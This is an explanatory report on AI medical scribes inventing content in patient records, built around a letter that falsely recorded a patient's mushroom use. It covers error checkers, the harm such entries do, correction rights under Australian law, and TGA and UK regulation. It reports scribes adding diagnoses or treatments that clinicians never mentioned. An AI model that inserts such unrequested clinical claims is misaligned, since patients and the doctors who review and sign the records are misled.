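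These checkers are good at finding errors like the mushroom claim when the transcript is correct, so one would probably have flagged the claim if a language model invented it. If the speech recognition software wrongly transcribed that Green took mushrooms, the checker would have found support for the false claim in the transcript. If the urologist dictated the letter after surgery, a checker would have needed the transcript of the earlier consultation, which the clinic may no longer have had.

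False alarms would be a burden even with a good checker. Suppose again that one note in 500 contains an invented drug history. At the GPT model's rates, the checker would have a good chance of catching it but would also flag about 44 of the other 499 notes:

499 × 0.089 ≈ 44

Gemini's rate would reduce that to about 13. Some of those flags would point to other real errors, but a doctor who has dismissed dozens of flags may dismiss the one that matters. The clinicians who checked samples from the census accepted almost every flag, and a doctor who accepts every one might delete a true statement.

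Fox and colleagues tried to get a model to detect omissions by rewording its instructions, optimising them with software and asking it several times, but none of this produced a usable checker. Their company's own checker had instructions not to count omissions as errors. Deleting those instructions didn't help, but an explicit instruction to look for important omissions had some effect.

They got better results by changing the task. The question "Is anything missing?" gives a model no particular statement to check. In one method, a model lists the facts in the transcript, and the checker looks for each one in the note. If a critical fact is absent, the checker flags the note and names the fact. The other method puts similar instructions into a single prompt and lets the model reason more.

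| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate list and checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt with more reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Even the better method missed almost two-thirds of the notes with omissions. Both did especially badly when the main statement of a fact was missing but the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The first method caught none of these 57 cases and the second caught four. A doctor who reads the whole note might still find the fact, so the harm may be smaller.

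The price is low enough for many clinics. Checking 20 notes a day would cost $9 with the first method and less than a dollar with the second. A bigger obstacle is that the methods performed differently on notes from real products. When Fox and colleagues tested them on 261 notes from the census, the methods flagged 51.7% and 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes with no verified error. After the researchers adjusted the single-prompt method to raise fewer false alarms, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those with no verified error. A clinic would have to adjust the method similarly using its own notes.

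A clinic that chose a checker only for how well it finds omissions could miss errors like the one in Green's letter. Adding an invented drug habit to a note doesn't remove any facts on the checker's list, so the note still looks complete. In a smaller test, the first method flagged only three of 20 notes with added or altered content. The clinic would need a second check for unsupported statements.

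A checker could also use the patient's earlier records. In a study by Chung and colleagues that the census cites, an AI checker with access to the record gave verdicts that matched clinicians' on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Such a checker might have flagged that Green's earlier records didn't mention mushrooms. The claim could still have been true, since new patients often tell a specialist things that no one has recorded, but the doctor would have had a reason to ask.

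### Reading it back to the patient, and a fixed checklist

Green recognised the error as soon as she read the letter, so she might have caught it earlier if someone had read her a summary at the end of the visit. The patient is the only person besides the doctor who is certain to have been there, and she knows more than the doctor about matters such as her own drug use. She might also notice omissions, which AI checkers are bad at finding.

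The studies of review and editing above did not test this remedy. At 150 words a minute, reading out a 400-word note takes almost three minutes, more than three times the average saving of 48 seconds. A doctor could read out only the history, medicines and allergies, but that would leave out the assessment, which may have contained the explanation for Green's bleeding.

Some patients would also hesitate to interrupt. Green had agreed to the recording because she didn't want to seem difficult. Reading back a note from the first visit would not have helped if the error came from dictation after surgery. The clinic could send the patient a draft of any later letter and wait a few days before sending it to the family doctor, unless the information was urgent.

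A fixed checklist would take less time. From the errors in their census, Fox and colleagues suggest that doctors check a few things closely before they sign:

- Do the allergies, medicines and doses match what the patient said?
- Could the examination in the note have taken place?
- Are the patient's name and sex correct?
- Does the note include the diagnosis that the doctor gave the patient?
- Has the AI recorded a planned test or treatment as already done?

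Recreational drug use isn't on the list, but a clinic could add it, along with alcohol and smoking, because such a false entry can harm a patient even if it is rare. The doctor would then also check whether the patient said she used the drug.

The list shows where serious errors were common in the census, but Fox and colleagues did not test whether doctors who use it catch more of them. Their AI checkers did better when looking for specific facts than when searching for anything missing, and the same may be true of people. Doctors could also start ticking the boxes without looking, as with any routine check. A clinic could test this by occasionally planting a false drug history in a practice letter and counting how many doctors notice it.

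## What can a false drug-use entry do to a patient, and how is it corrected?

If the doctor who signs a letter misses an error in it, other people may act on that error. Green worried most about her compensation for a workplace injury. An assessor who read that she used illegal drugs might have doubted her account of the injury or blamed the drugs for a slow recovery.

The letter also created a medical risk because it gave a false explanation for earlier bleeding around her kidney. A doctor who believed it might have told her to stop taking mushrooms and not looked further for the real cause. The risk would have been greatest if the bleeding had returned, because a new doctor would have found the false explanation in her file.

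Gefen does not report that Green lost any compensation or that a doctor treated her differently because of the letter, and nothing in the press accounts suggests either. The only known harms are her distress and the trouble of getting the letter corrected.

### Does a record of drug use change how doctors treat a patient?

Doctors can overlook a physical illness because of something else in the patient's history. Xanthos (2026), in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, describes this problem in patients with a mental-health diagnosis, where it is called diagnostic overshadowing. A record of drug use could plausibly have the same effect.

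The experimental evidence is mostly about wording. *Words Matter*, which describes a workshop for health professionals, summarises two experiments with written cases. In the first, by Goddu and colleagues, medical students and junior doctors read about a patient with sickle cell disease, a painful inherited blood disorder. Those who read a version with biased language thought worse of the patient and were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers. One of the biased terms was "sickler", according to *When Words Shape Care*. In the second experiment, mental health professionals were more likely to judge a patient's character and recommend punitive measures if the case called the patient a "substance abuser" instead of a more neutral term.

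*Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* found no such effect in 221 real hospital stays. Patients whose doctors used stigmatising language in their notes did not differ significantly from the others in how often they started medication for addiction, left against medical advice or returned within 30 days. But the hospital had a strong addiction service, and most of the stigmatising language was the word "abuse" rather than something harsher. With so few stays, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

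The experiments show that a few words in a record can change a clinician's decisions, at least in written test cases. None of this research tests Green's situation directly, which would require giving doctors the same case with and without a mention of psychedelic mushrooms and comparing how they investigate the bleeding.

A false drug history is also hard to disprove. People who use drugs sometimes hide it from clinicians because of stigma, as *There's a lot of people who love them* notes, so a doctor could mistake an honest denial for concealment. Green's urologist believed her, but a doctor who had never met her might not have. Some doctors also put their doubts about patients in writing. In *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, Park, Saha and colleagues (2021) read 600 notes by 138 physicians and listed discrediting the patient as one of five ways the notes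 expressed negative feelings.

### From one letter to many records

The urologist's letter went to Green's family doctor, who would normally keep it on file. Any later referral to another specialist might have repeated the drug history or included the whole letter. Clinics can also upload letters to My Health Record, Australia's national electronic health record, where other clinicians can read them. The press accounts don't report whether either happened.

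Clinicians often copy each other's text. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a note by a different author. An Australian hospital doctor quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives* wrote that "often wrong information is perpetuated" because colleagues cut and paste.

An entry can also become harder to question as it ages, because its origin is lost. British GPs describe this problem with penicillin allergies in *Healthcare professionals’ experiences of de-labelling erroneous penicillin allergy records in general practice*. Many of their patients have an allergy on file that they probably never had, sometimes recorded 15 or 20 years earlier, and the GPs can't tell who recorded it or why. A doctor who found the mushroom claim in 2040 would have the same problem.

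Insurers and compensation assessors can get the file if the patient consents. A doctor must check what the patient agreed to and send nothing more, according to *Giving access to health information* (2019), guidance from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator. If an insurer asks for documents about a particular condition, sending the entire file is generally an unauthorised disclosure. A urology letter might therefore have stayed out of Green's compensation case, unless her kidney problem was part of the claim or she had signed a broad consent. The press accounts don't describe her injury, so it is hard to say how likely an assessor was to see the letter.

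### Why a correction may not reach every copy

Correcting the first letter does not change the copies unless somebody passes the correction on and somebody else acts on it. The best evidence of how often this process fails comes from penicillin allergy records. When hospital testing rules out an allergy listed in a patient's record, the hospital asks the family doctor to delete the entry.

Powell, Hearsey and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes of a penicillin allergy de-labelling implementation intervention in a UK hospital*, followed 138 patients whose GP records still listed an allergy that the hospital had ruled out. They found evidence that the hospital had asked the GP to update the record in 94 cases, and the GP surgery did so in 42 of them. Both steps worked for only 30% of the patients:

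42 / 138 ≈ 0.30

Letters can go missing or unread. In *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital*, 13 family doctors answered a questionnaire about patients whose allergy a hospital had ruled out. Only three said the discharge letter mentioned the change, while five said it didn't and five said they had received no letter. When the researchers checked the hospital's records, they could confirm the omission in only one case.

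A deleted entry can also come back. Xanthos cites a 2026 study in which a penicillin allergy wrongly reappeared in the records of 15 of 88 patients (17%) within a year, even though their clinicians shared an integrated electronic system.

The comparison with Green's case is imperfect. An allergy usually has its own field in the record, while a remark about mushrooms may be in the middle of a scanned letter, where it is harder to find and delete. But a family doctor may pay more attention to an apology for a false drug claim than to a routine line in a discharge letter.

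### How often do patients find errors?

In the largest American survey, 21.1% of patients who had read their notes said they had found a mistake, not counting typing errors. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) describes the survey, which invited 136,815 patients at three health systems to take part in 2017 and received 29,656 responses. The percentage is based on the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about errors.

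Of the readers who found a mistake, 32.4% called their worst one somewhat serious and 9.9% called it very serious. For every 1,000 readers, about 211 found a mistake, including 89 who thought their worst one was at least somewhat serious. Of those 89, 21 thought it was very serious.

Bell and colleagues sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes by type. Wrong diagnoses made up 27.5%, errors in the medical history 23.9%, and errors in medicines or allergies 14.0%. Errors in the social history, which covers drug and alcohol use, made up 6.7%. One patient in recovery found that the record still listed them as an active drug user. Another had been sober for six years, but the record mentioned social drinking, and new doctors believed it. A further 6.5% involved notes about the wrong patient, including one that contained someone else's history of binge drinking.

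Swedish patients reported errors more often. Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues (2023), in *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, analysed answers from 12,334 people who responded to a notice in the national patient portal in early 2022. Errors were reported by 50.7% of those who had received mental health care and 36.0% of the others. The figures were lower in two smaller surveys, at 17.8% of 445 portal users in *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* and 12.4% of 210 patients in *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*.

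The figures probably vary partly because of who answered. People who have found an error have more reason to fill in a survey about their records, and a third or more of the Swedish respondents had opened theirs over 20 times in a year. Patients also decided for themselves what counted as an error, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements with the doctor. The figures are for patients who ever found a mistake, not notes that contain one, so they can't be compared with the error rates of AI scribes. Both large surveys took place before scribes were common.

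About 42% of the Swedish patients who found a mistake or omission in their records did nothing about it. Bärkås and colleagues suggest that some were afraid of being a bother, much as Green was when she agreed to the recording. The portal also had no tool for requesting a correction.

From 2015 to 2021, patients in the Swedish region of Uppsala could attach comments to their notes for clinicians to see. Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, analysed 1,655 comments and found that 35.7% were about inaccuracies, such as a note that named the right foot instead of the left. But clinicians had no legal duty to read the comments, and the function disappeared when the portal's technology changed.

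### Who is least likely to notice?

In the American survey, readers with no education beyond high school were 43% less likely to report a serious mistake than those with a four-year degree. People who spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely to report one than English speakers, and Asian patients were 37% less likely than white patients. Young adults and men also reported fewer serious mistakes. It seems more likely that some people in these groups miss errors or hesitate to call them serious than that their notes are more accurate.

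Patients who had read four or more notes were three times as likely to report a serious mistake as those who had read one.

All of these people had at least logged in and read something, so the surveys don't cover patients who never look. Xanthos points to literacy, language and digital skills as barriers to using an online record. A false drug history would probably last longest in the file of someone who faces all three. Many patients also never see the letters their doctors send each other.

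### Correcting a record in Australia

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 gives patients a right to see and correct the information that private health providers hold about them. Australian Privacy Principle 12 covers access, and OAIC's *Australian Privacy Principle 13* (2019) covers correction. Public hospitals follow state and territory laws, and Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory also have laws covering private records, according to Avant's *Electronic and paper medical records*. The press accounts don't name Green's state, so the steps below follow the national rules.

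The patient can ask either the specialist or the family doctor for a copy of the record, because the right of access covers everything a practice holds, including letters from other doctors. The practice can suggest a request form but can't require one. It should normally answer within 30 calendar days, although private providers in New South Wales have up to 45, according to IPC NSW's *Providing access to health information*. The practice can charge a reasonable amount for copying and staff time, but not for the request.

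A practice can refuse to release a patient's notes on grounds such as a serious threat to someone's safety or an unreasonable impact on another person's privacy, but not because the notes embarrass a doctor. The privacy ground could apply if an AI scribe had mixed up two patients, although the practice should then consider blacking out the other person's details and releasing the rest.

The right of access may extend to the recording and transcript behind an AI draft. The OAIC lists listening to an audio recording as one way to give access, and a practice "holds" information that another company stores for it if the practice keeps the right to deal with that information. A patient in Green's position could therefore ask for the recording and transcript, if they still exist. The guidance dates from 2019, before AI scribes were common, so how it applies to their recordings and transcripts is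 less certain than how it applies to letters.

A patient can ask the practice to correct the record. Under OAIC's *Correcting health information* (2019), a practice must take reasonable steps to correct information that is inaccurate, out of date, incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. It can't charge for this and should normally respond within 30 days. A patient's disagreement doesn't make a medical opinion inaccurate, so for an error like Green's, it would help to identify both the false factual claim of drug use and the opinion based on it. That opinion, the suggestion that mushrooms caused the bleeding, has no basis without the factual claim.

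The practice must also act, even without a request, if it is satisfied that something is wrong. A family doctor who receives a corrected letter must therefore deal with the old one.

An incorrect entry may stay in the record even after it is corrected. OIC Queensland's *Privacy case note #2, 2021* (2021) describes a patient whose doctor had retracted a diagnosis. The health service still refused to remove all references to it, because it wanted to preserve the historical integrity of the record. Such a policy makes sense because a later doctor may need to know why a colleague chose a treatment. But a crossed-out drug history can still influence whoever reads it. In Victoria and the ACT, a provider who thinks an incorrect entry could cause harm may have to move it to a separate record that other clinicians generally can't see.

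If the patient asks, the practice must take reasonable steps to notify anyone it gave the incorrect information to, unless that is impracticable or unlawful. It should tell patients they can ask for this. RACGP's *Use and disclosure of health information* goes further, telling GPs they must notify recipients, without mentioning a request. It also recommends keeping detailed records of who received what. Without them, a practice may not know whom to notify.

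Each practice is responsible only for notifying the recipients it sent the information to. If Green's family doctor had forwarded the letter to another specialist, she would have had to ask the family doctor, not the urologist, to notify that specialist. The duty to notify also applies only to recipients that the Privacy Act covers, such as private health providers and federal agencies. For others, which could include a state compensation authority, the OAIC describes notification as best practice.

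If the practice refuses to correct the entry, it must explain why in writing and tell the patient how to complain. The patient can then have a statement added to the record saying she believes the entry is wrong. The statement should usually fit on one page, and the practice must make it apparent to anyone who uses the record, for example with an electronic flag. This is a weaker remedy than a correction because the false claim stays in the record and readers have to decide whom to believe.

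A patient who is still dissatisfied can complain to the regulator, the OAIC, but should first give the practice time to respond. Avant's *Doctor justified in refusing to give patient access to medical records* describes a dispute over access in which the patient complained within seven days. The commissioner found no breach of the duty to give written reasons, because the practice's time to respond had not run out.

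Patients who complain can also face demands for payment. Avant's *Information Commissioner clarifies doctors’ obligations to provide patient with access to records* describes a specialist practice that ignored a patient's second request for records. After the OAIC began to investigate, the practice sent the patient a $440 invoice for time spent reading the Privacy Act and dealing with the complaint. It offered to give the patient its letter to their GP once they had paid. Under OAIC guidance, a fee for getting advice on how to respond to a request is excessive.

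### The steps Green is known to have taken

| Step | What the press accounts report |
|---|---|
| Getting a copy | Green read the letter, but it is not known how she obtained it |
| Asking for a correction | She complained, and the urologist issued a corrected document |
| Having other recipients told | Not reported |
| Attaching a statement | Not needed for the urologist's letter, because she corrected it |
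| Complaining to the OAIC | Not reported |

Arutz 7 reported on the corrected document but didn't say whether the family doctor received it or removed the original. Green could find out by asking the family doctor for a copy of her file and a list of everyone who received the original letter.

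## Who is responsible, and what do regulators require?

Green's urologist was responsible for the letter's accuracy, whether or not an AI scribe drafted it. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (AHPRA) holds clinicians responsible for checking what a scribe writes. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia, says AHPRA's guidance on AI clarifies duties that clinicians already have under their codes of conduct. It also tells health professionals that they are responsible for verifying what goes into a patient's record.

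Sean Stevens, who chairs the RACGP's digital health group, accepts that "the doctor is still responsible for what goes into the notes" (Attwooll, 2026, *‘Little oversight’*). He advises doctors to read all of a scribe's output and to take particular care over medicines, doses, recommended treatments, and references to left or right. Recreational drug use isn't among his examples, but a doctor who read the whole letter would still have seen the mushroom claim.

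### Clinics, vendors and insurers

The doctor's duty doesn't determine what the clinic or the vendor owes the patient. A clinic may choose the scribe and decide how much time its doctors have to check drafts. The Australian Department of Health (2026) noted in a February briefing that some vendors promise health professionals 30% more revenue with no extra hours or consultations. A clinic that bought a scribe for that reason might not give its doctors more time for checking, but AHPRA would still hold the doctor responsible for a missed error.

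Vendors are even further removed from patients because, as Digital Rights Watch points out, their main contract is with the health provider. Patients can see little of what the vendor promised and have no control over it. The Australian Medical Association, which represents doctors, wants the law to state clearly what developers are liable for, presumably because it thinks the law is not clear now.

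It is uncertain how insurers would treat a claim over an AI scribe's error. Digital Rights Watch reports that insurers have told GPs they won't cover malpractice that results from one. But the GPs it quotes describe only a warning that "the AI did it" would be no defence if a patient sued, and an insurer can still pay the damages when a doctor loses a case. One of these GPs also admitted to not having read the warning in detail, so the interviews are weak evidence that any insurer has excluded such errors from its cover.

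Digital Rights Watch describes two California lawsuits over AI scribes, both about recording patients without their consent. In one, a patient sued a large health system after finding a statement in his online record that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. He says neither is true. The case therefore involves a disputed entry in a medical record, although the legal claim is about privacy.

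Law firms cited by Digital Rights Watch predict that courts applying ordinary negligence law would probably hold a doctor liable for failing to correct a scribe's mistake. Green's case would be a poor test of that prediction, because negligence claims generally require proof of harm, and she is not known to have suffered any financial or medical harm.

### When is an AI scribe a medical device?

If a scribe is a medical device, its vendor has legal duties of its own. Under the TGA's guidance, this depends on what the product is for. A scribe that only records, transcribes and summarises a consultation, or drafts a letter for the doctor to review, is an administrative tool. One that suggests diagnoses, treatments or tests, or generates its own clinical conclusions, is likely to be a medical device. The same task can fall on either side of the line:

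| Task | Administrative tool | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a referral letter | Passes on what the doctor said or documented | Adds a suggested diagnosis or treatment |
| Summarising a patient's record | Organises the information without judging its importance | Selects or interprets information to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |
| Answering questions in a chatbot | Helps the user find information | Offers clinical conclusions that the doctor had not reached |

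A vendor's marketing can also make a scribe a medical device. The TGA gives the example of two scribes that both only summarise consultations. If one vendor advertises that its scribe guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes, that scribe is a medical device and the other is not. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't exempt a product with a feature that suggests diagnoses. An update that adds such a feature can turn an administrative tool into a device.

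A vendor normally has to enter a device in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before selling it. Software is exempt if it only makes recommendations to a health professional, doesn't replace their judgment, shows how it arrived at each recommendation and doesn't analyse information from another medical device. The vendor of exempt software must still notify the TGA and be able to show that the product meets basic safety and performance principles.

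Green's letter suggested that mushrooms could explain her bleeding, which is a clinical conclusion. If the urologist said this aloud and the software wrote it down, the software was doing administrative work. If the software generated the suggestion itself, it did something the TGA expects only of a medical device. But the legal test depends largely on whether the vendor designed or sold the product to draw conclusions, and one sentence in a letter doesn't show that.

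### The TGA's review of AI scribes

The TGA had doubts about AI scribes at least a year before the press reported Green's case. In a July 2025 report, it said users had reported that scribes often proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned. It concluded that vendors might be breaking the law by supplying such products. According to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*, the report called for a review of whether scribes were devices and, if so, whether they complied with the rules.

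In August 2026, the TGA's Tracey Duffy told a conference in Sydney that the review had "moved into compliance action" against companies that supplied a device without approval. According to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), she said the review had found products expanding beyond their original purpose, AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and too little monitoring of products already in use. She said some action could follow within 12 months. The TGA does not plan new laws, because it considers the existing ones fit for purpose.

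The results came out by late October. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the TGA identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 responses to a voluntary survey, then examined the 12 most widely used scribes. Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two needed more investigation, and two were unlikely to be devices. When Digital Rights Watch published its paper in July, no AI scribe was on the register.

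The review is strong evidence that many popular scribes do more than take notes, but it doesn't show how often they make mistakes. The TGA told Digital Rights Watch in writing that the review would not assess how companies had trained and validated their AI models. So either of the two products that probably aren't medical devices could invent drug histories more often than any of the eight that probably are.

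Vendors still mostly describe their scribes as administrative tools. Heidi Health's website said that one of its features could help by "suggesting possible diagnoses", but the company told Digital Rights Watch that this meant bringing up information from the consultation to support the clinician's own thinking. It said it had technical safeguards against generating diagnoses and a usage policy that prohibited users from asking for them. The safeguards matter more than the policy because the TGA wants vendors to prevent foreseeable misuse through design before they rely on warnings.

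Information Age names Heidi among the companies whose products the TGA examined, but doesn't report which group each product fell into. *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the software industry largely welcomed clearer guidance but warned against stifling innovation.

In its February briefing, the Health Department wrote that many AI products, including medical scribes, fall outside the framework for medical devices and "have little oversight". Attwooll reports that the Guardian obtained the heavily redacted document through a freedom of information request. In April, the department told its expert advisory group that quality assurance relied on clinicians reviewing the output before it entered a patient's record.

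The TGA has since published its results and clearer guidance, so the briefing is somewhat out of date. But it still describes how regulation applies to a scribe that only transcribes, summarises and drafts letters. Privacy and consumer law cover such a product, but the TGA doesn't assess its accuracy before doctors start using it.

### What Digital Rights Watch found

*Off the Record*, a July 2026 paper by the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, argues for stricter regulation. The group interviewed GPs, held a workshop with organisations that represent patients, people with disability, young people, women and migrant communities, and corresponded with regulators. It also commissioned the firm AWO to review the data practices of scribes on the Australian market. The group wrote to seven vendors, but only Heidi Health and Silknote replied.

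The paper's best-known figure, 6.7%, comes from a review of 60 medical providers' privacy policies. The researchers chose providers that AI scribe vendors listed as customers, along with others they had identified as scribe users. Only four of the 60 explained the use of AI scribes in a privacy policy. Thirteen had not published a policy, and among the 47 that had, the share was 8.5%.

The sample was not random, and providers featured on vendors' websites may differ from typical ones. The figure also doesn't show how many clinics record patients without telling them. A clinic with an outdated policy may still ask every patient aloud, as Green's urologist's clinic did. But Australian privacy law requires providers to explain in their policies how they collect personal information, and most of these providers apparently had not updated theirs.

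Avant collected the paper's examples of errors from people who attended a webinar. One scribe recorded breast cancer on the wrong side. Another left the word "not" out of a letter, so a patient without epilepsy appeared to have it. A third recorded chest pain after the patient had denied it. The epilepsy error is much like Green's, because it put a false history into a letter. But these are short anecdotes from unnamed people, with no record of how many correct notes the same scribes produced.

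The Privacy Act generally requires providers to get consent to collect health information. Digital Rights Watch argues that a quick "Are you okay for me to use an AI scribe?" isn't enough if the patient doesn't know which product it is or how long the company keeps the data. One practice put up a waiting-room poster that told patients they consented by reading it. In some states, recording a private conversation without everyone's consent may also be a crime.

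A father told the group that a GP used a scribe during his young son's appointment without asking. He found out only because he heard the GP talking and asked whether the GP was speaking to him. The note nevertheless included a statement that he had consented. It is unclear whether the GP, a template or the scribe produced that statement, but the case shows that a written record of consent can be false.

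Some patients who refuse a scribe lose access to the doctor, as happened with the Melbourne psychiatrist who turned away new patients. Digital Rights Watch, which is not a regulator, argues that her consent form is unlawful because consent must be informed and voluntary. The TGA's guidance partly supports this view. Under the guidance, health professionals must tell patients about a scribe and give them enough information to decide, and patients can withdraw consent at any time. Professionals "should" offer another way of taking notes if a patient asks, but this falls short of a clear right to refuse the scribe and still see the same doctor.

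Digital Rights Watch wants the OAIC to state that right explicitly. It also wants an official list of approved products, and wants vendors to show that their products are safe and accurate before selling them. Under its proposals, the government's AI Safety Institute would test scribes for bias, and clinics would have to audit their AI notes regularly and track error rates. Patients would gain a legal right to have their data erased, and nobody could draw conclusions about a patient from the absence of an AI-written note.

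Doctors' organisations disagree about the group's central demand to treat all AI scribes as medical devices. The Australian Medical Association supports TGA regulation because scribes play a "supportive role in clinical decision-making". Stevens of the RACGP told newsGP shortly before the paper came out that a scribe should count as a medical device only if it helps to make diagnoses or recommends treatment.

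Stevens's position has the advantage of not imposing device rules on software that works like a dictation machine. But a summary can harm a patient without recommending anything. The sentence "She is microdosing psychedelic mushrooms" contains no diagnosis or treatment, yet it could change how the next doctor investigates her bleeding.

### Are AI scribes medical devices in England?

Two accounts of how the United Kingdom regulates AI scribes contradict each other, and neither matches the current rules. Digital Rights Watch urges Australia to follow the United Kingdom, where it says a scribe that summarises is automatically a medical device. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that none of the 27 scribes in use in England's National Health Service (NHS) comes under the device rules.

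Digital Rights Watch relied on NHS England's June 2025 guidance, which required any scribe that summarised to be at least a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. The regulator, the MHRA, replaced that position on 29 July 2026. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments is a medical device.

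On the same day, NHS England told hospital leaders the same thing in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter that the MHRA's chief executive also signed. Summarising alone therefore no longer makes a scribe a medical device in England. But Stanciuc's statement is too broad, because the device rules apply to any scribe with diagnostic features.

The British and Australian rules are now almost the same, and some examples in the regulators' guidance match nearly word for word. The Australian rules are slightly stricter about letters. A scribe that drafts them from a patient's record stays outside the Australian device rules only if it doesn't decide which parts of the record are relevant. If the TGA adopted the current British position, as Digital Rights Watch asked before the MHRA's announcement, very little would change.

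Even the 2025 position allowed a Class I scribe to go on sale without certification by an outside body, which British law requires only for devices in Class IIa or above. Many vendors also seem to have ignored the 2025 position. Digital Rights Watch cites a study of 118 scribes available to British clinicians, only nine of which explicitly claimed Class I status. The researchers could find six of those nine on the MHRA's register.

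The July decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. They argued that it leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products without training to do so. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. It also argued that a summary that informs a diagnosis supports the doctor's decision "in all but name".

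The RCP is right about marketing, since the MHRA, like the TGA, gives the example of two identical scribes with different advertising. But a company can't choose its product's regulatory status through marketing alone. The MHRA also considers the product's features and what a reasonable user would expect from it, and doesn't accept a disclaimer that contradicts them.

A scribe can also go beyond its intended purpose by accident. The MHRA expects vendors to reduce the risk of hallucinations, but says that unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". If an AI scribe in Britain produced a false record of a patient's drug use and a medical explanation based on it, that error alone would not make the scribe a medical device, even though an independent accuracy test would be most useful for this kind of error.

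### What the NHS expects instead

NHS England makes hospitals and GP practices responsible for much of the safety work. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells them to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, train staff, and make sure users approve every output before anyone acts on it. They should also audit their notes regularly and collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the vendor's. NHS England's July letter adds that contracts should let hospitals and practices audit a vendor's compliance and respond to new risks, including when the vendor updates its AI model.

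NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks that their paperwork is complete but doesn't endorse any product. The registry therefore has the same weakness as the process in Ontario, where the purchasing agency relied too heavily on what vendors submitted.

The English guidance is clearer than the Australian documents about who might pay for a mistake. NHS organisations may be liable for claims involving AI, particularly where they owe patients a duty of care they can't delegate. A patient could then pursue the organisation without having to work out whether the microphone, the language model or the doctor was at fault. The organisation can use contracts to shift some of the cost to the vendor.

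England's consent rules for AI scribes are less strict than Australia's. NHS staff should mention the scribe at the start, but they don't need the patient's explicit agreement because it supports the patient's direct care. In a representative poll of 4,039 adults commissioned by Healthwatch England, the national patient watchdog, 81% said they wanted health professionals to tell them about a scribe and ask for consent (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, July 2026).

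Of the 2,795 people who had an appointment in the previous year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of their doctors probably didn't use one, so this doesn't show that clinics were hiding their use of scribes. Only 37% were comfortable with scribes writing letters after appointments, compared with 45% for recording, transcribing and summarising. And 69% said they would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's accuracy.

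Healthwatch England also collected 44 volunteered accounts. In one, a patient who worked in health care noticed a false diagnosis in a summary, which staff eventually corrected and called a typo. Stanciuc describes other errors that the watchdog gathered. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no damage to the coating around the nerves. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned it.

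The Prozac error closely resembles Green's because it gave the patient a drug history that nobody had discussed. But self-selected stories can't show how common such errors are, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians do. It wants services to tell patients about scribes when patients book. It also wants regulators to agree on how clinicians must check summaries and where patients can report problems.

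England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has also launched an investigation, the law firm Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reported in August.

### Would any of these rules have helped Green?

The table is written for the case where an AI scribe caused the error in Green's letter, which nobody has confirmed. If the urologist misspoke while dictating, only the duty to check the letter would clearly apply.

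| Rule or proposal | Could it have prevented the error? | Could it have revealed the error? | Whom could it hold responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors must check AI drafts (Australia and England) | Yes, if the doctor read the letter closely | Not after the doctor approved it | The doctor |
| Patients must give informed consent (Australia) | Only if Green had refused the scribe | Perhaps, if the clinic had warned her to look for errors | The doctor, for failing to ask properly |
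| Vendors must register medical devices (Australia) | Perhaps, if the scribe also suggested diagnoses | Unlikely | The vendor, for selling an unapproved device |
| Health services audit notes and monitor scribes (England) | Perhaps, if earlier audits had found similar errors | Only if the audit included her letter | The health service, for poor monitoring |
| Vendors prove accuracy before sale (Digital Rights Watch) | Perhaps, if the tests covered false histories | No | The vendor, for inadequate testing |

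The duty to check was the rule most likely to stop the letter, and it already applied. Fortune (2025) reported an English case in which a similar requirement did not keep an AI tool's false diagnoses out of a patient's record. The tool belonged to a low-risk device class whose outputs a clinician must review before they enter a record, but the practice apparently failed to deal with the errors. Classifying Green's scribe as a low-risk device would therefore have added little protection if the urologist had still signed the letter without reading it properly.

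Asking for consent would have prevented the error only if Green had refused the scribe, and she might have been too polite to refuse even after a longer explanation. But a clinic could also use the consent conversation to tell patients that scribes make mistakes, offer them a copy of every letter and explain how to report an error. That would take a few seconds and might help even patients who are happy to use the scribe.

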